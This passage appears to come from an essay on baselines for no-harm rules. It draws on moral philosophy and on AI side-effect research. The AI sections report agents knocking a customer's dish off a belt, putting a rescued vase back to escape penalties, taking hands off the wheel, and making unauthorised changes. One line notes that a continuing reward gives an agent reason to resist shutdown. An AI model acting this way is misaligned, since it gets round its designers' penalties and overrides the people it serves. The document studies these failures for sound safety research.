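Pressing button 99 on Norcross's machine also passes the no-harm rule, although the visitor could just as easily have pressed 0 and spared the victim entirely. Eggleston defends the verdict that she benefited him and addresses Norcross's objections one by one.

Norcross objects that the agent's act led to agony. Eggleston answers that a doctor's painful treatment can still be a benefit if worse pain was coming anyway. Norcross also objects that the victim need not have suffered at all. Eggleston replies that this shows only that pressing 0 would have been a greater benefit. He answers the remark that this act must be harmful if any act is by saying that none of her options was harmful. He agrees that only a monster would deliberately choose 99, but calling an act a benefit gives its agent no credit.

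Eggleston then reverses the case. Vincent will enjoy extreme pleasure, say 100 units, if nobody presses a button. Button 99 reduces this to 99 units, and so on down to button 0, which leaves him with none. A visitor, Angela, presses 99. Reasoning parallel to Norcross's implies that she benefits Vincent, since he gets nearly the maximum and she could have left him with nothing. Eggleston finds it more natural to hold that she harmed him, because she took away a little of the pleasure he was about to have.

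Another variation adds eleven buttons to the original machine. Button 100 causes the same agony as pressing nothing, and buttons 101 to 110 cause progressively more. If pressing 101 to 110 is harmful because it makes things worse for the victim, then pressing 99 seems not to be harmful, because it makes things better. Eggleston argues that this creates a dilemma for Norcross, who holds that the conversation determines what an act is compared with. If pressing 99 still counts as a harm, the verdict is even less plausible than before. If it now counts as a benefit, then adding buttons that nobody presses has changed a harm into a benefit.

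Norcross takes the first option. Pressing 0 is as easy and safe as ever, so people in practically every conversation will still compare 99 with 0 and count pressing 99 as a harm. His more damaging reply is that, once we have listed the options, we know that 99 was the second-worst thing the visitor could do, far worse than 0 and no easier. Learning that it was technically a benefit doesn't improve our view of her choice "even a smidgen". If Eggleston is right about harm, Norcross argues, then facts about harm are morally irrelevant here.

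Eggleston's reversed case is good evidence that people often measure harm from what was about to happen. But Norcross's reply matters more to someone writing a rule. Eggleston can class the visitor's act as a benefit and still call her a monster, but a rule that forbids only harm would permit the act. With the eleven extra buttons, the rule forbids 101 to 110 and permits everything from 0 to 100. In Vincent's case it forbids every button. The inaction baseline therefore sets a minimum, and the agent needs a separate instruction to choose the best of several equally easy options.

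### A kick and a song

In *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, Johansson and Risberg (2025) argue against the worse-than-nothing account using cases in which an agent does two things at once. In one, Alexander kicks Brian very hard while singing him a nice song, and would still have kicked him if he had not sung. In the other, Alexandra kicks Brianna less hard while singing her a very nice song, and would still have sung if she had not kicked her.

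Suppose a person is at 0 if the agent leaves them alone. The invented numbers below are sums of the pain of the kick and the pleasure of the song.

| | Alexander and Brian | Alexandra and Brianna |
|---|---|---|
| Kick | −10 | −4 |
| Song | +4 | +10 |
| Actual result | −6 | +6 |
| Act under examination | The song | The kick |
| Result without that act | −10 | +10 |
| Nearest-alternative verdict | Benefit of 4 | Harm of 4 |
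| Result if the agent had done nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Inaction verdict | Harm of 6 | Benefit of 6 |

The inaction baseline absurdly counts Brian's only comfort as a harm and Brianna's injury as a benefit. This happens because the baseline removes everything the agent did to the person, while the verdict concerns only one of those things. A rule with this baseline would let an agent hurt people as long as it did them a larger favour at the same moment.

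A defender could insist that each agent performs a single act of singing-while-kicking. Johansson and Risberg answer that this is a strange view of acts. It also rules out saying that Alexandra did one harmful thing and one harmless thing, which she plainly did. They then consider four ways to repair the definition.

- **Judge the person instead of the act.** On this version, an agent harms someone who ends up worse off than if the agent had done nothing to them. Alexander harms Brian, which is right, but Alexandra does not harm Brianna. Johansson and Risberg reply that harming someone just is doing something that harms them, and Alexandra's kick does.
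- **Judge the agent's total effect.** Alexander's total effect is −6 and Alexandra's is +6, and it is plausible to call only his harmful. But this no longer tells us which acts are harmful, and the total depends on the harm and benefit that each act does.
- **Remove the act and anything that would have replaced it.** If Alexander would still have kicked Brian, the baseline is −10 and the song is a benefit of 4, as it should be. But suppose Alexander wants to show off his multitasking. Without the song he would have talked while kicking, and if he could neither sing nor talk he would have left Brian alone. The baseline returns to 0, and the song is again a harm of 6.
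- **Imagine that the agent did only this one act, and compare that with doing nothing.** The song alone gives +4 and Alexandra's kick alone gives −4, so both verdicts come out right. But suppose a woman injects someone with two chemicals that cause enormous pleasure together and enormous pain separately. Each injection on its own would have been worse than nothing, so both count as harmful, although the recipient feels only pleasure. Johansson and Risberg also find it odd that the harm done by an actual event should depend entirely on two situations that never occurred.

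These objections defeat the account as a definition of harm. But a rule can remove the act and stipulate that the agent's other simultaneous acts stay as they were, instead of predicting what the agent would have done. Johansson and Risberg don't discuss this option. The song is then a benefit of 4 even if Alexander is a multitasker, Alexandra's kick is a harm of 4, and each chemical is a benefit given the other.

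This version has its own loophole. If someone gives a victim two lethal poisons at once, removing either one alone would not save the victim, so neither counts as a harm. To close the loophole, the rule would also have to compare everything the agent did to the person with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at all. With both comparisons, the rule forbids the two poisons, Alexandra's kick, and Alexander's kick and song taken together, but it permits the song and the chemicals. Someone still has to decide where one act ends and another begins.

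### When the agent interrupts something

Johansson and Risberg criticised Immerman in *Against the Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm* (2023) but have since softened that criticism. Two of their earlier cases involve an agent who interrupts events already under way.

In Birthday Night, Batman asks Catwoman, a golf expert, which clubs to buy for Robin. She recommends an excellent set and he buys it. Her next most likely reply would have led him to buy a cheaper set. If she had not responded at all, he would have unknowingly bought an even better one. Suppose the three sets are worth 8, 3 and 10 to Robin, respectively. Her advice then benefits Robin by 5 on the nearest-alternative baseline but harms him by 2 on the inaction baseline.

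In Dark Knights, Phil asks the coach the way to the library, and the coach chokes him. The coach would otherwise have given him correct directions. If the coach had done nothing, Phil would have gone into the wrong building, where the coach's equally aggressive brother would have choked him. The choking counts as a harm on the nearest-alternative baseline but not on the inaction baseline.

Johansson and Risberg originally thought both inaction verdicts were wrong. They still find the criticism fairly persuasive, but they concede that the verdicts are "not obviously unacceptable". Batman was already going to buy a present and Phil was already on campus. On the most natural reading, each process would have ended the same way if Catwoman or the coach had been absent, so it is defensible to measure harm from that end point. Johansson and Risberg see no such defence for the kick and the song,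 because Alexander's singing doesn't interrupt any such process.

The concession is easier to accept for Catwoman than for the coach. A rule that used *expected* harm would usually permit her advice, since nobody would expect an ignorant buyer to choose better than an expert. Even perfect foresight would not help in Phil's case, because a coach who knew about his brother could choke Phil without breaking the rule. Woollard attributes similar failures in the tests for doing and allowing to the false assumption that an agent who does harm must make the difference to whether it occurs.

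### What the baseline forbids and lets through

With an inaction baseline, a no-harm rule forbids an agent from making anyone worse off than they would have been if left alone. The rule does not restrict how the agent treats people who end up better off than that. Immerman describes a driver who finds a stranger freezing to death on a lonely road and offers him a lift for an enormous sum. The stranger lives, so the driver has benefited him, even if the terms are objectionable.

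The table applies the rule in its simple form, judging each act after the event and without the additional comparison for simultaneous acts.

| Act | Verdict | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking someone who would otherwise have been safe | Forbidden | Correct, whatever worse attack the agent had in mind |
| Giving a smaller present than planned, or none | Permitted | Correct where the agent owed nothing |
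| Neglecting a dependant | Permitted | Loophole |
| Relieving a little suffering when relieving all of it was as easy | Permitted | Loophole |
| Rescuing someone on extortionate terms | Permitted | Loophole |
| Killing someone whom a rival gangster would have killed anyway | Permitted | Loophole |
| Hurting someone while doing them a larger favour | Permitted | Loophole |
| Comforting someone while hurting them more | Both acts forbidden | Over-prohibition of the comfort |
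| Giving good advice that prevents a lucky mistake | Forbidden | Over-prohibition |
| Injuring a dog to stop it attacking a child | Forbidden, if the rule protects dogs | Over-prohibition |

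## Doing nothing over a sequence of decisions

Suppose Batman gives Robin the golf clubs, which are worth 8 to Robin, and the Joker then persuades Batman to take them back. Immerman thinks intuitions about this case conflict, and his account explains why. If we judge the giving and the taking together, we imagine Batman doing nothing from before the gift. Robin would still have ended up with no clubs, so the harm is 0. If we judge only the taking, we imagine Batman doing nothing from after the gift. Robin would have kept the clubs, so the harm is 8.

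Anyone writing a rule has to pick one answer, even though a philosopher can accept both, and the choice matters more for an agent that acts thousands of times. AI researchers ran into this problem while trying to prevent side effects, which are unwanted changes an agent makes to its surroundings while doing a task. Most of the early work, from about 2018 to 2021, used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward.

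### Three points of comparison

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward after every action. The agent then receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β × d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

where sₜ is the state of the environment at step t, aₜ is the agent's action and r is the reward for the task. The baseline state is s′, d measures how far the actual state has departed from it, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

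The table gives three possible baseline states for an environment without chance events. I(s) is the state that follows s if the agent does nothing for one step, and Iᵗ(s) is the state that follows s if it does nothing for t steps.

| Baseline | Formula | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | s′ₜ = s₀ | The environment as the agent first found it |
| Inaction since the start | s′ₜ = Iᵗ(s₀) | The environment as it would be now if the agent had never acted |
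| Stepwise inaction | s′ₜ = I(sₜ₋₁) | The environment as it would be now if the agent had skipped only its last action |

For Batman's second act, the first two baselines give a harm of 0 and the stepwise baseline gives 8. The first two agree because only Batman changes anything in the story. They differ when the environment also changes by itself.

The measure d is not a measure of anyone's welfare. Krakovna and colleagues mainly use *relative reachability*, the average loss in how easily the agent can still reach each possible state:

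d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) × Σ max{0, R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s)}

The sum runs over all |S| states. R(x; s) is 1 if the environment is already in state s, smaller if s is many steps away from x, and 0 if the agent can't reach s. As in the harm formula of Richens and colleagues, the maximum counts losses and ignores gains. A second measure, *attainable utility*, tracks how well the agent could still pursue a range of other goals. Results with either measure apply to a no-harm rule only where the changes matter to somebody.

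### Interfering with changes the agent did not cause

The Sushi environment is a small grid representing a conveyor-belt restaurant. The belt carries a dish one square to the right after every action, and a customer eats the dish if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. It can get there just as quickly whether it leaves the dish alone or steps onto the belt and knocks the dish off.

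With a starting-state baseline, the penalty works as follows:

1. At the start the dish exists, so the agent can still reach many states that contain it.
2. If the customer eats the dish, all those states become unreachable. The agent incurs a penalty for this loss although it did nothing to cause it.
3. If the agent knocks the dish off the belt, the dish survives and the penalty is smaller.
4. Both routes earn the same 50 points, so the penalty decides between them and the agent takes away the customer's meal.

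Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*. They scored agents from 0 (undesired behaviour) to 1 (desired behaviour), averaging over 20 training runs. With the starting-state baseline, agents using the relative reachability or attainable utility penalty scored 0, whereas an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With either inaction baseline, agents scored close to 1 under every penalty, because the customer also eats the dish in the baseline. They chose the weight β separately for each penalty and environment to give the best average result, so a badly chosen weight doesn't explain the scores of 0.

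This is a more active version of the mistake in the case of the doctor and the progressive disease, which used the patient's earlier condition as the baseline. A no-harm rule that used the customer's starting condition would also permit the agent to take the dish, since the customer was hungry before and is no worse off now.

Other designs produced the same behaviour. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, rewarded agents for keeping possible future tasks achievable. A neural-network version interfered with the sushi an average of 0.64 times per episode without an inaction baseline, and 0.05 times when the baseline was inaction since the start.

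In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) tested agents on larger boards where patterns of cells grow and die under the rules of Conway's Game of Life. Some boards contain "spawners", which create new living cells at random. Agents trained with a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state tended to destroy the spawners and the new patterns. On those patterns, these agents were less safe than agents trained without the penalty.

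### Undoing its own work

The Vase environment has the same kind of belt, but this one carries a vase, which breaks at the far end unless the agent removes it first. Removing it earns the agent 50 points, and the agent then has nothing else to do until the episode ends after 20 steps.

If the agent had never acted, the vase would have broken. When the baseline is inaction since the start, an intact vase therefore counts as a departure, and the agent may keep being penalized for it. Suppose the penalty is 1 point per step. An agent that removes the vase at step 2 and leaves it on the floor loses 18 points over the remaining 18 steps and finishes with 32. If it instead puts the vase back on the belt, a behaviour called *offsetting*, and the vase breaks four steps later, it loses only 4 points and finishes with 46.

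Krakovna and colleagues tested eight kinds of penalty with this baseline. Five produced offsetting, one avoided it some of the time, and the two that penalised only irreversible losses avoided it. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so agents with those two penalties had no penalty to escape. Every penalty did well with the stepwise baseline, because the agent is penalised once, when it acts, and can't undo the penalty by reversing the action. The starting-state baseline also did well here, since the vase was intact at the start.

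A no-harm rule that counts only losses therefore doesn't necessarily push an agent to undo a good deed, but it permits the agent to do so if the baseline is inaction since the start. Suppose a hospital puts a dying patient on a ventilator and disconnects him the next day for no good reason. He would have died if the hospital had done nothing since his admission, so disconnecting him doesn't count as a harm under this baseline. Under a stepwise baseline, both disconnecting him and taking back Robin's clubs count as harms.

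### Delayed effects and inaction rollouts

The stepwise baseline misses harms that take time to appear. If the agent puts an intact vase *onto* the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, so the action seems harmless. When the vase later breaks, the baseline for that step starts with the vase already about to fall, so it breaks there too.

Researchers fix this with *inaction rollouts*. After each action, they simulate two futures, one in which the agent took the action and one in which it skipped it. In both, the agent then does nothing more. The difference between these futures is the delayed effect of that one action.

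To compare the whole of the two futures, Krakovna and colleagues give each state a rollout value

RV(s) = (1 − γ) × Σ γᵏ V(Iᵏ(s))

where the sum runs over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. V is whatever the penalty protects, and γ is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later steps. The penalty then uses RV(s′ₜ) − RV(sₜ). If V is 1 while the vase is intact and 0 afterwards, putting it on a belt where it will break k steps later costs γᵏ. With γ at 0.9, the cost is 0.81 for a break two steps away and about 0.35 for one ten steps away. Earlier work compared the two futures at a single later step, which misses anything that happens after that step.

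A rollout simulates the agent stopping after one action, which makes the first part of any longer procedure look very harmful. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the example of an agent that can jump but can't plan its landing, because in the simulation it does nothing after the jump. By the same reasoning, a surgeon's first incision would count as killing the patient. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating the agent's actual plan instead, though a rule that does this relies on the agent to carry out the plan.

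### When undoing is desirable

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues changed their recommendation because of another small example. An agent has to go from a house to a shop. It opens the door to leave, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside.

Suppose the agent loses 10 points if the vase breaks and 1 point for stopping to close the door. With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, it loses the 10 points as soon as it opens the door, because nobody closes the door in the simulated future. Once the agent is outside, the baseline includes the broken vase. Closing the door would lose the agent another point without recovering any of the 10, so it leaves the door open. If the penalty counts gains as well as losses, closing the door would also add a second penalty for saving the vase. With inaction since the start as the baseline, the agent would still be at home and the vase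 would be intact, so the agent loses 10 points if it leaves the door open and only 1 if it closes it.

A strict prohibition with the same baseline and rollouts would err differently, by forbidding the agent to open the door at all, even if the agent firmly intended to close it.

Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both undo an earlier action. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish them by whether the undone effect was part of the task. Saving the vase was the task, whereas opening the door was only a means of getting to the shop. They therefore recommend a baseline of inaction since the start, together with a reward that continues as long as the task's result lasts. An agent that earns points at every step while the vase is safe has no reason to put it back on the belt.

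Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to this solution. A reward large enough to prevent undoing may also make the agent ignore harm caused by the finished result. Many tasks have no single moment of completion. And an agent that keeps earning points after finishing has a reason to resist being shut down. They propose using a causal model to find the consequences of reaching the goal, protecting those, and letting the agent undo everything else. They know how to state this for tasks with a definite goal state, but not for tasks in general.

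A review by Naiff and Goel (2023), *Low-impact agency*, suggests a compromise based on time. The agent commits to a plan covering a fixed number of steps, and we compare the whole plan with inaction from the start of the plan. If the plan covers the trip to the shop, it has to include closing the door. Naiff and Goel argue that undoing something soon afterwards is often useful, but undoing it much later can do severe harm because other people may have made decisions that depend on it. This is probably the most practical choice for a written rule. With a window of an hour, the hospital could not excuse disconnecting the patient by pointing to his condition on admission. The writer still has to choose the length of the window, and rollouts are still needed to account for harms that appear after it closes.

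### Chance events

The formulas above assume that inaction has one definite result. Krakovna and colleagues describe an idle agent in a room where a person who enters knocks over a vase one time in ten. The agent shouldn't interfere when that happens, and it shouldn't break the vase the other nine times. This requires comparing its behaviour with what the person would have done on that occasion, not with a 10% chance of a broken vase. A simulator can replay the episode with the same random numbers, which corresponds to keeping the background factors fixed in a causal model. Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to make this comparison outside a simulator.

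SafeLife uses a distribution of inaction outcomes instead. To score a finished episode, Wainwright and Eckersley run the board without the agent and sample 1,000 states from the end of the episode onwards. They take another 1,000 states after the agent's run. For each sample, they calculate how often each type of cell occupies each square, then measure the least movement of cells needed to turn one pattern of frequencies into the other. Because the samples are finite, two runs without an agent still differ by about 10% of the average number of randomly changing cells.

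Comparing distributions works well for a board where a random pattern soon grows back and nobody cares which cells are alive, but less well for people. Treatment 2 raises survival from 50% to 80% but kills patients who are allergic to it. A comparison of distributions would show the higher survival rate but not the 10 in 100 patients it kills who would have lived without the treatment.

A distribution does help in chaotic surroundings, where almost any movement eventually changes many details. Comparing one actual future with one inaction future there penalises every action. Lindner and colleagues warn that an agent penalised this way either stops acting or, if the designer lowers the penalty, does real damage that the penalty can't distinguish from chaotic changes. Comparing probabilities that average over outside disturbances could avoid this problem.

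### When doing nothing is dangerous

Doing nothing is usually safe for a cleaning robot, but for an agent driving a car on a motorway it probably means a crash. Krakovna and colleagues noticed in 2018 that using such a crash as the baseline excuses smaller harms. On a winding road, the stepwise baseline always contains a crash, so the agent isn't penalised for spilling coffee in the car. If the crash has a value of −100 and the spill −1, spilling the coffee counts as a benefit of 99. Wainwright and Eckersley point out a worse possibility, that the agent might take its hands off the wheel because doing nothing counts as the least disruptive option.

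Using inaction since the start as the baseline avoids both problems if the car was parked when the agent took charge, because the car stays parked and the coffee stays in its cup. But Lindner and colleagues note that the agent may take over from a human driver while the car is moving, and then this baseline also includes a crash.

Researchers disagree about whether a baseline has to be safe. Lindner and colleagues say that it should represent a policy under which the agent does no harm. Krakovna and colleagues said in 2020 that it should represent what happens by default, even if that is bad, because the agent doesn't cause it. Their view works for the sushi example, since the agent has no responsibility for the restaurant, but it works badly for the car example, where letting go of the wheel leads to a crash only because someone has already given the agent control.

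The obvious fix is to replace "nothing" with a safe fallback, such as following the road or pulling over. Krakovna and colleagues found such a fallback hard to define without reference to a particular task, and Lindner and colleagues say that designing one from expert knowledge takes time and isn't always possible. Someone writing a rule for one kind of machine has an easier job than a researcher looking for a general formula, because they can name a fallback for that machine.

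### What recent work uses

The stepwise baseline is still in use. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, used it for a gridworld agent that can smash vats, some of which have a person trapped inside. They rejected the starting state as a baseline because it penalises changes the agent didn't cause. They also rejected inaction since the start, because penalties for one action can keep accumulating. Their penalty compares each action with doing nothing for one step and averages the losses across many randomly generated goals.

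In one of their layouts, a vat with a person inside stood on the shortest route to the goal. An agent with no penalty smashed the vat to get past and so rescued the person in 98.7% of episodes. With the side-effect penalty, the rescue rate fell to 0.3%. Leaving the person in the vat has the same result as inaction, so the penalty gave the agent no reason to help. Tong and colleagues had to add a separate reward for improving the person's situation, which raised the rate to 99.8%.

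In a gridworld, "do nothing" is one of the available actions, but a language-model agent acts by writing text. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, note that the agent's actions are often implicit in what it writes, which makes the set of possible actions hard to define. For such an agent, doing nothing could mean issuing no command, asking the user a question or handing the task back.

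Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, solve this by designating a baseline action for each situation, such as deferring or taking no action. In this stepwise comparison, several weaker evaluators score both the proposed action and the baseline action, and the penalty is the sum of the differences between the two scores. They tested the method on software repairs and text adventure games, where the rate of violations closely matched their targets. They also prove that the agent always takes the baseline action once the penalty has enough weight. The guarantee therefore relies on the baseline action being safe, and doing nothing in the moving car is not safe.

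Another candidate baseline is an agent that always delegates to a human. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a 2021 proposal by Kosoy that uses this agent's expected performance. Delegation works as a fallback only if the human is ready to take over.

Most recent tests of language-model agents don't use inaction as a baseline. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, each with a list of the changes that the user has authorised. The evaluation replays all the agent's successful changes on the starting state to check whether the task was completed, and counts any change outside the list as collateral damage. Across 11 language models, 15.2% of runs included an unauthorised change, with rates from 5.5% for the best model to 25.9% for the worst. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, the figure was 12.8%.

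An authorised list removes the need to define a null action. It also prevents an agent from hiding a change by reversing it, since the original change remains in the record. But it measures permission rather than harm, as the paper acknowledges. An agent can do harm within its permissions, and an unauthorised comment on a ticket may harm nobody.

Other tests cover parts of the same problem. According to *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), ClashBench measures whether agents complete a request by disrupting a task already under way. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) contains 50 scenarios in which an agent must repair damage that a computer-using agent has already done. A stepwise baseline gives no credit for this desirable kind of undoing.

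### How each failure would appear in a log

Investigators need more than a list of the agent's commands. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) audits the state-changing requests in more than 5,800 runs, because its automatic checks would have passed an agent that completed the task but also created a second record by mistake. The audit covers what each agent requested and how the platform responded, but not the final state of the environment. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) says that evaluators often can't list unrequested side effects in advance and need to review the whole run separately to find them.

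To identify the failures below, a log should also record the state before and after each action, changes made by others, and the baseline and penalty the agent calculated.

| Failure | Baseline that encourages or permits it | Pattern in the log | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference | Starting state | The agent stops a change that was already under way, without advancing its task | Run the agent with no task and see whether it still intervenes |
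| Harmful offsetting | Inaction since the start | The agent completes the task, then reverses the result | Compare the final state with what the user asked for |
| Missed delayed harm | Stepwise inaction without rollouts | A loss occurs long after the action that led to it, and no penalty appears | Trace the loss back through earlier actions |
| Failure to clean up | Stepwise inaction with rollouts | A penalty appears when the agent creates a hazard, and the agent then leaves the hazard in place | See whether the agent could have removed it cheaply |
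| Excused damage | Either inaction baseline, if idling is dangerous | The agent does minor damage without penalty while the calculated baseline contains a disaster | Recalculate the penalty against a safe fallback |
| Letting go | Stepwise inaction, if idling is dangerous | The agent issues null actions just before an accident | See whether it was in control at the time |
| Freezing | Either inaction baseline in chaotic surroundings | The agent stays idle although it could do the task | Lower the penalty and see whether it starts to act |

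The check for interference comes from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 formal definition. They remove the task reward and ask whether any behaviour still scores better than the baseline policy. If so, the penalty itself gives the agent a reason to intervene.

Offsetting is harder to judge from a log because closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both appear as an action followed by its reversal. To tell them apart, investigators need a record, written before the agent began, of what the user wanted it to achieve.

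## The agent's absence as the baseline

The absence baseline compares what happened with how everyone else would have fared if the agent had not been there. It can therefore count harm that an agent causes just by being present. For example, a robot that stalls in a hospital corridor can block a stretcher, and a visitor with influenza can infect a ward by sitting quietly beside a bed. Neither counts as harm under the inaction baseline, which leaves the robot and the visitor where they are.

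### Gauthier's proviso

This baseline is central to *Morals by Agreement* (1986), in which the philosopher David Gauthier argues that self-interested people would accept moral rules as the terms of a rational bargain. What people get from a bargain depends on what they bring to it, so someone who brought goods taken by force would gain unfairly. Gauthier therefore needs a rule for how people may treat one another before they agree on anything. He adapts one from John Locke, who held that people may take land or goods out of common use if they leave "enough, and as good" for others.

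Gauthier's rule, which he calls the proviso, forbids people to worsen the situation of others except where this is necessary to avoid worsening their own. He measures worsening from what the other person could have expected in the agent's absence. He also states the proviso as a ban on bettering one's own situation through interaction that worsens someone else's. On this second wording, which Hubin and Lambeth (1988), in *Providing for Rights*, consider perhaps his clearest, an act violates the proviso only if two things are true:

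- The other person ends up worse off than they would have been in the agent's absence.
- The agent ends up better off than it would have been in the *other person's* absence.

Suppose a man is drowning in a pond and a passer-by leaves him there. He would also have drowned if she had been elsewhere, so she has failed to better his situation but hasn't worsened it. If she pushed him in to steal his coat, she violated the proviso, because without her he would be dry and without him there would be no coat to steal. If she pushed him in and gained nothing, she did not violate the proviso on the second wording. Torek (1994) stresses in *Liberties, Not Rights* that the proviso forbids gaining by harming others, which is narrower than forbidding harm.

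Gauthier's example of two people fishing on the same river has the same structure. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each would catch 10 fish a day alone, but the upstream fisher dumps waste in the water and cuts the downstream catch to 4. The downstream fisher is 6 fish a day worse off than if the polluter were absent. But the polluter would catch 10 whether or not anyone lived downstream. Because he gains nothing from his neighbour, Gauthier holds that he doesn't violate the proviso. A plain no-harm rule with an absence baseline would forbid the pollution, because only the downstream catch counts under that rule.

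Gauthier uses the proviso to derive rights. If other people were absent, you could use your own strength and skill but not theirs, so each person has an exclusive right to their own powers. Someone who seizes a farmer's crop gains from his labour and leaves him worse off than if she had stayed away, so she violates the proviso unless she compensates him fully. Full compensation covers his net loss, which may be less than the market price.

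The main argument for using the agent's absence as the baseline is that it removes the effects of force. Torek contrasts Gauthier with the economist James Buchanan, who starts the bargain from the distribution that results when people prey on each other and defend themselves. Gauthier objects that victims would have no reason to keep such a bargain. Once the predation has stopped, nobody would benefit from resuming it, so a threat to resume it is not credible.

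An absence baseline doesn't remove natural advantages, however. Lehning (1990), in *Right constraints?*, objects that people come to Gauthier's bargain with a "knapsack" of unequal talents whose contents nobody has agreed on. Lehning contrasts Gauthier with the political philosopher John Rawls, who refuses to adjust anyone's share by estimating how they would have fared outside society.

### What the proviso lets through and what it forbids

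Hubin and Lambeth object that the proviso lets people impose a huge loss on someone else to avoid a tiny one of their own. Torek notes that Gauthier requires them to keep the other person's loss as small as possible, but the smallest possible loss may still be huge.

Torek also argues that the proviso protects property far less than Gauthier thinks. Suppose a farmer works a rich plot where his neighbour would have grown 100 sacks of grain in his absence. She grows only 60 on the poor land that is left, so under the proviso she may take 40 of his sacks without paying. This leaves him worse off than he would be in her absence, but it only brings her back to the 100 sacks she would have had in his absence. If he is a bad farmer and grows only 30, she may take them all and still have less than if he had never come.

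Hubin and Lambeth also object with a case of two slave owners, one horribly cruel and the other even worse. If the first were absent, the second would own his slaves. The slaves are therefore better off than they would be in the first owner's absence, so he does not violate the proviso. This loophole depends on letting someone else take the first owner's place. If the baseline keeps that place empty, his slaves would have been free, and he harms them.

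An absence baseline still forbids too much when nobody replaces the agent. Hubin and Lambeth imagine a bounty hunter who catches a wrongdoer and returns him to his victim for punishment. Nobody else would have found him, so he is worse off than in the hunter's absence, and she has earned a fee that she could not have earned in his absence. Gauthier's proviso forbids this, although it seems perfectly permissible. A plain no-harm rule with an absence baseline would also forbid it, as well as many arrests. Gauthier could reply that the proviso describes a world in which everyone obeys it. Hubin and Lambeth think he means it that way, but then it gives no guidance on how to respond to a wrong.

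It is also unclear what "worse off" means. Hubin and Lambeth imagine a Dr. Demento, who puts people into a trance at night and makes them work in his laboratory. They wake fully rested and never find out. If welfare consists of health and experience, they are no worse off than they would be in his absence. If it also includes getting what they want, he harms them, because they presumably don't want anyone to use their bodies this way. But then someone who can manipulate people's wants can change what counts as harming them.

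### Never meeting and failing to agree

Viminitz (2016), in *Getting the Baseline Right*, agrees with Gauthier that nobody would rationally comply with a bargain that leaves them worse off, but disagrees about the baseline. Gauthier compares the bargain with what would have happened if the parties had never met, while Viminitz compares it with what would happen if they failed to agree. Viminitz holds that the difference is often a matter of life and death.

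Suppose an armed band arrives at a village whose harvest is worth 100. Without an agreement, the band will burn most of the fields and leave the village with 20. The two sides agree that the band will take half the harvest and go. The village is 50 worse off than if the band had never come, but 30 better off than if the talks had failed.

Viminitz may well be right that the villagers would be rational to pay. But a no-harm rule with this baseline would permit any extortion in which the threat is worse than the demand, and a more brutal threat would permit a larger demand. Comparing the deal with the band's absence avoids this problem, because threatening more damage wouldn't make a larger demand permissible.

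### How long the agent has been away

The absence baseline also needs a date. The agent could be missing in any of these ways:

- **Absent now.** The agent is away while the act takes place, but everything it did earlier remains.
- **Absent since an earlier date.** The baseline also leaves out everything the agent has done since that date.
- **Never existed.** The baseline leaves out the agent's whole life and everything that followed from it.

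According to Norcross, one of the two baselines that Eggleston defends removes the agent from the scene at the time of the act. Hubin and Lambeth point out that a momentary absence makes the proviso too strict, because it would forbid ordinary competition. They imagine two people who have often helped each other and now compete for the same object. The loser would have obtained it if the winner had been away that day. If the winner also gains something from the contest itself, such as a reputation for winning, the proviso forbids the win. A plain no-harm rule is stricter still, because it forbids the win even if the winner gains nothing from having had a rival.

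The rule is more lenient if the agent's absence is assumed to start earlier. If the object is worth 5 to the loser, and the winner's past help was worth 30, the loser is still 25 better off than if the two had never met.

Removing the agent's whole existence can change things unrelated to its conduct, such as who inherits the throne in Kagan's king case. Removing the agent for a shorter period avoids this.

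### Harm by being there

An agent's presence can create a danger, as with the influenza patient by the hospital bed and the machine that arms itself when somebody sits down. It can also cause a rescuer to leave. Suppose an actor on his lunch break goes to the beach in a lifeguard's uniform. The real lifeguard assumes that the actor has come to take over and goes home. A swimmer then gets into trouble, and the actor stays in his deckchair while she drowns.

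If he had been present but idle, she would still have drowned, so he did her no harm under the inaction baseline. If he had not been on the beach at all, the lifeguard would have stayed and saved her, so under the absence baseline his presence caused her death.

This result is consistent with keeping the agent's place empty, because the helper was already there. The lifeguard was on duty before the actor arrived, so the baseline should preserve him as part of the surroundings. Norcross's Back-Up would have stepped into a role that was open only because the agent was missing, so an absence baseline excludes that help. The distinction is harder to draw when two people arrive together and either could have done the job.

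An absence baseline identifies what the actor's presence caused, but it doesn't show that he was at fault, since he may not have known that the lifeguard had left because of him. It also counts many effects of innocent presence as harm. Someone who buys the last ticket leaves the next person in the queue without one, and every car on a busy road slows the cars behind it. A rule with this baseline therefore needs a minimum size for harm, or an exception for people who take no more than their share of a common resource.

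### Credit for earlier benefits

A longer absence removes more of the agent's good deeds from the baseline. The agent can then destroy some of what it gave and still leave everyone at least as well off as they would have been if the agent had been absent.

Suppose an engineer builds a water system worth 100 units for a village, and years later wrecks parts of it worth 60. The village still has 40.

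| The engineer is absent | Village without the engineer | Village now | Verdict on the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the day of the damage | 100 | 40 | Harm of 60 |
| Since before the system was built | 0 | 40 | Benefit of 40 |
| For all time | 0 | 40 | Benefit of 40 |

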